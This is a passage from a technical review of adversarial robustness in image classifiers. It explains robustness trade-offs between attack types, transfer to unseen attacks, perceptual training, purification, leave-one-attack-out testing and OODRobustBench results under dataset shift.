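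$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\eta = 0.02$. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, since its mean is only 0.02 from zero and its standard deviation is 1. But the sum of all 10,000 features has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 97.7% of the time.

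An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, here 0.04, can shift every weak feature to give it the distribution of the opposite class. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can't do that, but can flip the strong feature from $y$ to $-y$. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier has an average error below one half across these two attacks, and a classifier that always answers $+1$ already has an error of one half.

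The proof compares two altered inputs. The $\ell_\infty$ attack on an input labeled $+1$ leaves the strong feature pointing to $+1$ but makes the weak features point to $-1$. The $\ell_1$ attack on an input labeled $-1$ makes the strong feature point to $+1$ and leaves the weak features pointing to $-1$. The two altered inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier's accuracy on one equals its error rate on the other. The same argument works with the signs reversed, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1.

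They also proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. In this case, the average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of positions the attacker can move the strong feature to.

The theorems assume that every feature is vulnerable to one of the two attacks, and that the budgets are just large enough to erase the evidence each attack targets. A photograph may contain features that survive both attacks, and a smaller budget would erase less evidence. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. Experiments are needed to determine whether the trade-off matters for real images.

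On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack but only 16.4% under an $\ell_1$ attack. A network trained against the $\ell_1$ attack kept 66.2% under its own attack and 53.4% under $\ell_\infty$, so robustness carried over much better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ than the reverse. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it could fail to carry over in either direction. Training against $\ell_1$ gave 78.5% accuracy under $\ell_1$ and 0% under $\ell_\infty$, while training against $\ell_\infty$ gave 91.1% under $\ell_\infty$ and 12.1% under $\ell_1$.

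### False robustness to an unseen attack

Testing with a new attack can also give a misleadingly high score. The MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 78.1% under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, higher than the 74.7% of the network trained against $\ell_2$ changes. But under the Boundary Attack, which uses only a network's decisions and not its gradients, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network scored 14.0%, while the $\ell_2$-trained network scored 81.7%.

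Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, where the dominant filters respond only to pixel values above a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0, and a perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can't raise them above the lower threshold. An $\ell_2$ attack can raise a few of them above it, but those filters have zero gradient below the threshold, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which pixels to change.

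This is the gradient masking that can inflate scores within one threat model, but here it appeared only under attacks not used in training. On the same network, PGD gave a reliable figure for $\ell_\infty$ and a badly wrong one for $\ell_2$. A tester who has checked that gradients work for the training attack has to repeat the check for each new attack, preferably by running one that doesn't use gradients.

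### Training one way and testing four ways

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks of the same type on CIFAR-10 against different attacks, then tested each network against all the attacks. Two of the attacks are not defined by an $\ell_p$ budget. StAdv moves parts of the image small distances, and ReColorAdv changes its colours. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ budget was 1.

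The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Trained attack" is the figure a seller would report after testing only with the attack used in training. The last column counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Trained attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.0 |
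| $\ell_\infty$ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 1.0 |
| $\ell_2$ | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 53.9 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

These results come from one test set, but a k-fold test with the attack used in training would estimate much the same quantity. By that measure, ReColorAdv training ranks first, StAdv training second and training against all four attacks last. The ranking reverses when the attacker can choose any of the four. K-fold testing would not reveal the reversal, because each fold would repeat the same comparison on other images from the same source.

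Laidlaw and colleagues use "union accuracy" for accuracy under several attacks together. It can't exceed the lowest figure in the row, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, including the most damaging one. It can be lower, because different attacks may succeed on different images. For the network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, the lowest score is 4.8% and the union accuracy is 1.0%. For a buyer who worries only about $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and StAdv, the network's union accuracy is between 1.0% and 4.8%, since dropping ReColorAdv cannot lower it.

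The gap between the lowest single-attack score and the union accuracy varies. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tramèr and Boneh, a network trained against both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks scored 65.7% under $\ell_\infty$, 62.5% under $\ell_1$, and 61.1% when an image counted only if it was classified correctly under both. The network classified most images correctly under both attacks or under neither. A tester can't assume this overlap, but can calculate the union accuracy without running more attacks, because the separate tests already record which images were classified correctly.

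### Why each attack needs several budgets

The drop from 49.0% to 19.2% between the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ columns depends partly on the attack budget. Laidlaw and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, twice the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and the network would have scored higher against a smaller one. When each kind of attack is tested at only one budget, the choice of budgets can therefore determine whether robustness appears to carry over.

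Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested five types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet: $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$, an attack that alters JPEG compression coefficients, and an elastic attack that warps the image smoothly. They ran each type at six or seven budgets, each double the one before, for 32 attacks in all. They give two rules for choosing the range of budgets. At the smallest budget, adversarial training should barely reduce accuracy compared with ordinary training. At the largest, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy of even adversarially trained networks, or alter images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately broke these rules by cutting the ranges unevenly, the $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they had in the full results.

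Testing across the full range of budgets showed that training against one attack sometimes lowers accuracy against others. Networks trained on elastic warping with a budget of 4 or more generally became more accurate against strong elastic attacks and less accurate against every other type. A test at one small elastic budget would have missed this. Because the pattern held across budgets, it can't be explained by the choice of one particular elastic budget and one particular $\ell_2$ budget.

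They also found that $\ell_2$ training was slightly worse than $\ell_\infty$ training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but better against all the other types. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, $\ell_2$ training also did better, with 12.3% accuracy under five attacks together, compared with 0.5% for $\ell_\infty$ training. A developer who can train against only one attack, and doesn't know what the attacker will do, has some reason to prefer $\ell_2$ to the more common $\ell_\infty$.

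The accuracies in this experiment are probably too high, for two reasons. The attacks were targeted, so each had to push the image into one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. Kang and colleagues were also not confident that their elastic attack came close to the worst case, even with 100 steps.

### Whether the trained score predicts the unseen score

The original robustness score would still be useful if the best classifiers remained the best under a new attack, even with lower robust accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on hundreds of adversarially trained networks with six unseen attacks. One used the training norm with a larger perturbation budget, and another replaced $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_2$ or the reverse. The others were StAdv, ReColorAdv and two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA, which limit the difference between the original and altered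 images as measured by a neural network.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for $\ell_\infty$-trained networks and 42 points for $\ell_2$-trained networks on CIFAR-10, and by an average of 22 points for $\ell_\infty$-trained networks on ImageNet. Part of the 42-point drop is probably due to the larger budgets used in testing. Those networks were trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, then tested on $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1 and $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. The $\ell_\infty$ changes can have an $\ell_2$ norm more than three times the training budget.

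Within the $\ell_p$ family, a network's trained score predicted its unseen score well. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the two scores and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in unseen scores between networks that the line explains. $R^2$ was above 0.7 in every setting, and higher when the budget changed than when the norm changed. A seller's $\ell_\infty$ score is therefore evidence about which of two classifiers will do better against $\ell_2$ attacks.

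The prediction was poor for most attacks outside the family. Among the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 networks, $R^2$ was close to zero for StAdv and LPA. A network that was much better under $\ell_\infty$ was often no better under StAdv's warping. ReColorAdv was the exception, with a good correlation, probably because a slight recolouring is also a small change to every pixel. In Laidlaw and colleagues' table, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network scored higher under ReColorAdv than under the $\ell_\infty$ attack it was trained on.

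Individual networks show how far the rankings can change. The network with the highest trained score, 70.7%, averaged 35.8% over the six unseen attacks. A network trained with hypersphere embedding ranked seventieth, with a trained score of 53.8%, but averaged 46.2% over the same attacks. Given what happened on MNIST, such an outlier should be retested with gradient-free attacks before anyone relies on it.

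Li and colleagues extended the fitted line to a hypothetical CIFAR-10 network with 100% accuracy under its $\ell_\infty$ training attack and predicted an average accuracy of only 52% against the unseen attacks. The 52% is not a reliable limit, because the extrapolation is long and the line fits loosely for several of the attacks. It still suggests that higher $\ell_\infty$ scores alone won't make networks robust to unseen attacks. Increasing network size, for instance, raised accuracy against the training attack much more than against the unseen ones.

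### Training against several attacks

A developer could respond by training against every attack they can think of. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. The "max" strategy runs all the attacks on each training image and trains on the most damaging result, while the "average" strategy trains on all the results. Both multiply the computation needed to craft examples by the number of attacks.

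On CIFAR-10, the max strategy raised accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together to 61.1%, from 16.4% with $\ell_\infty$ training alone and 53.1% with $\ell_1$ training alone. Without a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, one network could have reached 66.2%, about 5 points higher. That loss seems worth accepting for someone who expects both attacks.

The loss in accuracy was larger with the four attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues. The max strategy gave the best union accuracy of their multi-attack methods, 21.4%, but its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ was only 25.7%, compared with 49.0% for the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ alone. Picking one attack at random for each training step took less compute but gave a union accuracy of 0.7%, hardly better than training on only one of the attacks.

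Training on more attacks also did little against attacks not used in training. The max-trained network scored 8.6% under PPGD and 1.1% under LPA, the two perceptual attacks. These are severe tests, since LPA reduced every network in the study to below 10%, but a buyer can't assume that protection against four known attacks will extend to a fifth.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing the list of attacks with one broad threat model that covers every change too small for a person to notice. Human judgement is far too slow to use inside a training loop, so they used a distance called LPIPS. It feeds both images through a neural network, collects the internal signals from each layer, rescales them into a vector $\phi(x)$, and takes the distance between the vectors:

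$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training searches for the worst alteration $x'$ of an image $x$ within a perceptual distance $d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$, and trains on it. It can compute this distance from the classifier's own activations or from those of a separate network such as AlexNet, an older image classifier. To check whether the distance matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements from online participants on whether two images looked the same. Across attacks, the average AlexNet distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who noticed the change.

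On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version reached a union accuracy of 27.8% under the four earlier attacks without training on any of them. The max strategy reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. Under StAdv, the AlexNet version scored 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on StAdv. On 100 ImageNet classes, the version that used the classifier's own signals reached 32.5% under five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training.

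Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 71.6%, and accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks was only 28.7%. Using the classifier's own signals kept clean accuracy at 82.4%, but union accuracy was 21.9%, almost the same as with the max strategy. LPA still reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% and that of the best ImageNet network to 2.4%.

It is also debatable whether the four attacks were unseen. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA succeeded on nearly all the images where $\ell_2$ or StAdv attacks succeeded, so the perceptual threat model largely contains the others. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) raise this objection in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* and reserve the word "unforeseen" for attackers who can do everything in the training threat model and more. By that definition, perceptual training succeeded by using a stronger attack. This result is still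 useful to developers, but it is weak evidence of robustness to attacks outside the perceptual budget, such as a conspicuous sticker on a road sign.

### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues asked when robustness to a training threat model $S$ should extend to a larger one, $T$. They treat the classifier as a feature extractor $h$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, followed by a final layer that chooses the label. The variation of $h$ over $T$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted alterations of an image, averaged over images:

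$$\mathcal{V}(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

If the final layer multiplies distances by at most $\sigma$, and the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in that layer's output, then the worst-case losses satisfy

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h, T)$$

Because $T$ contains $S$, the worst alterations under $S$ and under $T$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features can't be further apart than the maximum in the definition. The final layer and the loss can increase that distance by factors of at most $\sigma$ and $\rho$. The left-hand side is the threat-model error between the seller's score and deployment, measured in loss instead of wrong labels.

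A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $\mathcal{V}(h, T)$. Variation regularisation therefore penalises variation over $S$, which the developer can measure, and assumes that low variation over $S$ implies reasonably low variation over $T$. This assumption seems plausible for a larger $\ell_\infty$ budget but may fail for a different kind of attack, such as warping. If it fails, the theorem gives no useful limit.

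In tests by Li and colleagues, adding the penalty to $\ell_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10 raised the average score over the six unseen attacks from 27.9% to 31.0%. All of the gain came from attacks outside the $\ell_p$ family. The $\ell_\infty$ score barely changed, but clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 72.9%, a large loss for a 3-point gain. The penalty worked better with perceptual training, where the average rose from 43.3% to 47.8% and clean accuracy rose by about a point. However, two of the six attacks in that average were perceptual, and perceptual training effectively includes such attacks.

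### Purification

Purification tries to clean the image before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) first add random noise to the image and remove patches of it to break up the attacker's pattern. A generative model then reconstructs the image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. They train the generative model on FGSM examples so that the classifier labels its reconstructions correctly.

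AToP's scores are far above those of adversarial training. With the same budgets as in Laidlaw and colleagues' table, it scored 71.2% under $\ell_\infty$, 73.4% under $\ell_2$ and 56.4% under StAdv, with 89.1% on clean images. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks. Both methods scored higher under StAdv than the network trained on that attack, although neither used it in training.

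But the evidence behind these numbers is weaker. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so AToP's lead over DiffPure may be chance. They don't report union accuracy, which could be anywhere from 1% to 56.4% given the three separate scores.

A more serious doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. RobustBench excludes systems with random steps because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Lin and colleagues properly accounted for the randomness by averaging gradients over repeated random draws, but in some of their tests the attacker treated the purifier as if it passed gradients through unchanged. This is a crude approximation, and a better one might find more adversarial examples. The choice of attack clearly matters for such systems. A version of AToP that only masked patches scored 92.0% against FGSM but 36.7% against 20-step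 PGD. Purification may well be the best of these defences against unseen attacks, but a buyer should ask for results from an attack designed for the whole system before believing a figure near 70%.

### The leave-one-attack-out test

All four replies raise the same practical problem of how to test a defence against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Leave-one-attack-out testing imitates the situation by hiding a known attack from the developer's training. With the seller's 10,000 images, it goes as follows:

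1. List the attacks that the buyer might plausibly face, and group them into families that alter images in similar ways.
2. Choose several budgets for each family.
3. Set aside a test fold of original images, and some validation images from the rest.
4. Leave out one family and train against all the others with the max strategy.
5. Choose the checkpoint and every other setting using only the families in the training set.
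6. Attack the test fold with the left-out family at every budget, using at least one attack that doesn't need gradients.
7. Repeat with each other family left out, training a new classifier each time.
8. Train one more classifier against all the families, and compare its score on each family with the score when that family was left out.

Step 5 is easy to break by accident. If a developer sees a poor StAdv score, changes the method and tests on StAdv again, StAdv has influenced development even though no training image contained it. The comparison in step 8 separates two explanations for a low score. An attack family that defeats the classifier even after training on it is a strong attack, while a large gap between the scores with and without that training means that robustness failed to carry over. For StAdv on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$-trained network scored 4.8% and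 their StAdv-trained network 53.9%, so most of the failure comes from not training on StAdv.

The full procedure takes a lot of computing time. With four families and five folds, steps 4 to 7 require 20 classifiers, and the max strategy runs three families of attack on every training image. If computing time is short, it is better to cut folds before families, because a single test fold of 2,000 images has a standard error of only about 1 point, while the differences between families in the CIFAR-10 results reach 50 points.

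The lowest score matters more than the average, because attackers choose whichever method works. The tester should also report the final classifier's union accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every attack family. No standard error can account for the uncertainty in generalizing from these families to future attacks, because the families are a few methods that researchers happened to invent, not a random sample of the attacks that could be used.

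### Choosing attacks that differ in kind

How informative the test is depends largely on the grouping in step 1. Training on $\ell_\infty$ and leaving out $\ell_2$ reveals little about robustness to warping, because robustness carries over comparatively well within the $\ell_p$ family. All the $\ell_p$ attacks should therefore be in the same group, just as altered copies of one photograph belong in the same fold. PPGD and LPA also belong together because both search the same perceptual threat model. ReColorAdv is a poor choice as the only left-out attack for an $\ell_\infty$-trained classifier, which tends to resist it anyway.

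To check whether two attacks belong in the same family, a tester can train a small network against each attack and test it on the other one. If both networks keep most of their robustness, the attacks are too similar to count as separate tests. A reasonable starting set for photographs has one family each of $\ell_p$, warping, colour and perceptual attacks. If attackers can physically reach what the camera sees, the set should also include stickers and other visible objects.

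Budgets for different attack families need a common scale, since a warp of 0.05 and an $\ell_2$ change of 1 are not directly comparable. One possible scale is the share of people who notice the change. Laidlaw and colleagues measured this by showing participants the original and altered images in random order, for one second each with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and recording how many people said the two were different. Budgets are roughly equal on this scale if the same share of people notice the changes. Identical pairs should be included as a check, because participants called 4.1% of them different.

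Finally, an attacker can combine families of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1 - \beta$ of another on the same image. For a linear classifier, mixing two $\ell_p$ attacks gains nothing, because it lowers the classifier's output by a weighted average of what the two attacks achieve separately, which can't exceed the larger of the two. This argument doesn't apply to mixing an $\ell_\infty$ change with a rotation and shift, because moving the image changes which weights apply to which pixels. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both of these attacks had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, allowing the attacker to mix them reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

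## Testing the same attack on new data

The buyer's photographs will differ from the seller's even if every attacker uses the method that the seller tested. A tester can measure how much this matters by keeping the attack, norm and budget the same and changing only the images. Li and colleagues did this on a large scale with OODRobustBench, the benchmark whose results on unseen attacks appear above.

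### How OODRobustBench works

Li and colleagues collected 706 classifiers. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The other 15 were trained against other kinds of alteration. Li and colleagues took 103 of the classifiers from RobustBench and 84 from other publications, and trained the rest themselves using 20 network designs and four methods of adversarial training.

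The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Eight are natural shifts, meaning separate collections of real images that show the same classes, with four for each original dataset:

- For CIFAR-10, two are newer test sets (CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2) that imitate the way the original was collected. CINIC takes pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet. CIFAR-10-R has drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of eight of the ten classes.
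- For ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection and ImageNet-R has artistic versions. ImageNet-A has photographs chosen because a standard network got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles and in odd places.

The remaining 15 shifts are corruptions, which a program applies to the original test images. They cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as low contrast, each at five levels of severity. The attack comes after the corruption and can change each pixel value of the corrupted image by up to the full budget.

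With four natural shifts and 75 corrupted versions of the test set, each classifier needs 79 tests under attack, plus one on the ordinary test images. AutoAttack would take too long, so Li and colleagues used MM5, a "minimum-margin" attack that is about 32 times as fast. On ordinary test images, robust accuracy under MM5 and AutoAttack differed by an average of 0.16 points, and they used a stronger version of the attack on two classifiers with a larger gap. On corrupted images, which they checked for ten classifiers, MM5 gave a robust accuracy at most 0.4 points above AutoAttack's. PGD with 100 steps overestimated robust accuracy by up to 5.6 points on the same images, so tests on new data also need a strong attack.

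To get one score for each classifier, Li and colleagues average the corruptions and the natural shifts separately, then average the two results:

$$R_{\mathrm{ood}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{75}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\sum_{j=1}^{5} R_{i,j} \;+\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i\right)$$

Here $R_{i,j}$ is the robust accuracy under corruption $i$ at severity $j$, and $R_i$ is the robust accuracy on natural shift $i$. Each natural shift therefore counts for one eighth of the score and each type of corruption for one thirtieth. These weights are reasonable for comparing classifiers, but they don't describe any particular deployment. For a buyer whose cameras work in fog, the fog result is much more relevant than the average.

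### How much robustness was lost

Robust accuracy under dataset shift was on average 18 points lower than in distribution for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 20 points lower for those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and 27 points lower for the ImageNet classifiers. The drop varied widely between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it was 38 points on CIFAR-10-R, 32 under low contrast and 30 in fog, but only 8 to 12 under the three types of noise.

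The score of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier under $\ell_\infty$ attack fell from 70.7% to 44.4% on the new data, and the score of the best ImageNet classifier fell from 59.8% to 23.6%. These results are from 2024, and the newest networks in the CIFAR-10 rankings are from 2023, so a buyer should look for later tests of the type of network they are considering.

Part of the loss comes from images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, because these also count as wrong under attack. The top CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly recognised images that the classifier still gets right under attack. This share was 76% on the ordinary test images and 58% on the shifted ones. If it had stayed at 76%, robust accuracy under shift would have been 57.7%, not 44.4%. So about half of the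 26-point loss came from ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar images, and the other half from correctly recognised images becoming easier to attack. For the best ImageNet classifier, ordinary mistakes account for about two thirds of the loss.

A tester should therefore report clean accuracy on the new data alongside robust accuracy. A classifier that misclassifies the new images even without an attack needs different fixes from one that misclassifies them only under attack.

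### The linear trend

For each shift, Li and colleagues plotted every classifier's robust accuracy on the shifted images against its robust accuracy on the ordinary test images, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points gained on the shifted images for each extra point on the ordinary ones. The table gives the lines for seven of the shifts, using CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The last column gives the robust accuracy each line predicts on the shifted images for a classifier that, like the seller's, scores 60% on the ordinary ones.

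| Shift | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | −2.69 | 0.99 | 56.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 4.41 | 0.86 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 0.99 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 0.99 | 40.6 |
| CINIC | 0.61 | −2.90 | 0.99 | 33.7 |
| Low contrast | 0.39 | −5.12 | 0.92 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 0.93 | 10.4 |

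Such a classifier scores about 19 points lower even on CIFAR-10.1, a fresh collection of similar photographs. The $R^2$ values are very high, so for any one of these shifts the in-distribution score predicts the shifted score well. But the predictions range from 10% to 56% across the shifts, and a buyer can't tell which line applies to their own photographs without testing some classifiers on them.

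All the lines come from the same classifiers, so the line for an average of several shifts is simply the average of their lines. For the four natural shifts, this gives a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.30. The corresponding figures for the 15 corruptions are 0.79 and −4.16. Averaging these two lines gives the line for the overall score:

$$R_{\mathrm{ood}} \approx 0.715\,R_{\mathrm{id}} - 5.23$$

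The formula predicts 45.3% for the top classifier, which scored 70.7% in distribution and 44.4% on shifted data. The equivalent ImageNet line, with a slope of 0.49 and an intercept of −5.77, predicts 23.5% for the best ImageNet classifier, which scored 23.6%. The lines were fitted to data that included these classifiers, so the close match isn't an independent test, but it shows how little most classifiers stray from the trend. If the network that led RobustBench in April 2026 follows the first formula, its 73.71% in distribution would fall to about 47% on shifted images.

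Li and colleagues observe that the most robust classifiers lose the most points under shift, and describe this as diminishing returns. That description is a little misleading, because a straight line with a slope below 1 means constant returns. A classifier that gains 10 points in distribution gains about 7 on shifted images, whether it starts at 40% or at 60%. In their CIFAR-10 table, the top classifier also kept 63% of its score under shift, compared with 58% for the weakest, which fell from 43.3% to 25.3%.

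Gains in in-distribution robustness can still carry over very poorly to a particular shift. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is about 0.1, so raising in-distribution robustness by 10 points raises robustness in fog by about 1 point. Extending the overall lines to a classifier with perfect in-distribution robustness gives a predicted robustness under shift of 66% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 71% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ attacks and 43% for ImageNet. Like the 52% predicted for unseen attacks, these figures come from a long extrapolation and aren't reliable limits.

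### Ranking classifiers by their in-distribution scores

In-distribution scores are a good guide to which of two classifiers will do better on new data if the gap between the scores is large. The 70.7% classifier beat the 43.3% classifier by 27 points in distribution and by 19 points under shift.

Small gaps between scores are much less informative. Five of the top seven CIFAR-10 classifiers scored between 66.0% and 67.7% in distribution. On shifted images, all five scored between 42.3% and 42.7%, and their order changed. The one that had scored 67.7% got 42.4%, slightly below the 42.5% of the one that had scored 66.0%. A seller's advertised lead of one or two points over a competitor is therefore almost no evidence of which product will be more robust on the buyer's images.

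Li and colleagues found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 between clean accuracy in distribution and robust accuracy under shift, so clean accuracy can't substitute for robust accuracy in these comparisons. The trend in robustness is therefore not just a by-product of the well-known tendency for classifiers with high clean accuracy on one dataset to have high clean accuracy on similar ones. On the OODRobustBench website, they add that clean accuracy and robustness usually trade off, so a linear trend in one gave no reason to expect a linear trend in the other.

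### A collapse that the average hides

The trend was a poor predictor for one network trained with HAT, a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. The network scored 60.9% in distribution, so the formula predicts 38.3% on shifted images, but it got 35.1%. That 3.2-point shortfall put it behind a network that had scored 4 points lower in distribution.

The results for three types of noise are far worse than the average. Under Gaussian noise, the network's robust accuracy fell by 46 points, to about 15%, while the line for that noise predicts 45.8%. It fell by 43 points under impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, compared with a predicted loss of 19. Under shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, it fell by 38 points, compared with a predicted loss of 12.

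The three noise results were a combined 81 points or so worse than predicted. Each corruption counts for only one thirtieth of the overall score, so this lowered the score by 2.7 points, which explains most of the shortfall. A buyer who saw only the two headline figures would not know that ordinary sensor noise could remove most of the network's robustness.

Li and colleagues don't explain the collapse. HAT doesn't always cause one. When a smaller CIFAR-10 network was trained with HAT against $\ell_2$ attacks, its score fell from 76.1% to 53.4%, slightly less than the fall from 75.9% to 52.2% for a network of the same design trained another way. They saw similar but milder drops in another published network and in some networks trained with advanced data augmentation, which varies the training images with changes such as rotations and colour shifts. A developer can't rule out a collapse by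 knowing the training method, but can check for one with little extra work by adding a few levels of noise, blur and contrast change to the test images and attacking the altered images. The lowest of these scores deserves at least as much attention as the average.

### How far to trust the trend

Croce and colleagues found a positive correlation earlier, when they introduced RobustBench. According to the OODRobustBench website, they tested 39 networks of two related designs on three shifts of CIFAR-10. The later study confirms the correlation with many more networks and shifts, which is good evidence that it isn't an accident of one small sample.

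Adversarial training also seems to make in-distribution scores more informative. Clean accuracy in distribution was almost unrelated to clean accuracy under Gaussian or shot noise for ordinarily trained networks ($R^2$ near zero), but $R^2$ was about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that noise harms some ordinary networks much more than others, while adversarial training gives every network some protection and so leaves less unexplained variation.

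But Li and colleagues trained most of the networks in the study themselves with a few standard methods, and networks made in similar ways can be expected to fall on the same line. To test this, they repeated the analysis with only the networks that other researchers had published. For CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ attacks, $R^2$ for the overall shifted score barely changed, from 0.98 to 0.99, but it dropped from 0.94 to 0.45 for Gaussian noise and from 0.93 to 0.63 for impulse noise. Someone comparing published networks can therefore rely on the trend for the overall score but not for noise, where the worst unexpected result also occurred.

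### Attempts to beat the trend

A developer might hope to do better than the trend, by finding a training method that protects new data especially well. Li and colleagues measure this with effective robustness, the difference between a classifier's shifted score and the score that the line predicts:

$$R'(f) = R_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) - \beta\left(R_{\mathrm{id}}(f)\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the fitted line. The HAT network has an effective robustness of about −3.2. A positive value means that the classifier keeps more robustness than its in-distribution score would suggest. It doesn't mean that the classifier is good, since a classifier with a low in-distribution score can beat a low prediction.

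Under dataset shift, none of the data augmentations, network designs, network sizes or training methods compared raised the shifted score far above what the in-distribution score predicted. The highest effective robustness, which measures this difference, was about 1.5 points. One of the better results came from variation regularisation, the penalty that Dai and colleagues designed for unforeseen attacks. It lowered the in-distribution score from 52.4% to 49.9% but raised the shifted score slightly, from 31.6% to 31.8%. A larger network raised the shifted score mainly by raising the in-distribution score. Increasing the number of weights from 36 million to 415 million raised the shifted score by about 3 points and the in-distribution score by about 4.

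If no known method does much better on new data than its in-distribution k-fold score predicts, a developer loses little by using that score to choose a method. But there is also no known easy way to close the gap of 18 to 27 points.

### Simulated shifts and real ones

Corruptions are convenient because a tester can apply them to images that already have labels, but they make a classifier look more robust than natural shifts do. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 60% robust accuracy in distribution, the fitted lines predict 43% under corruptions and 32% under the natural shifts.

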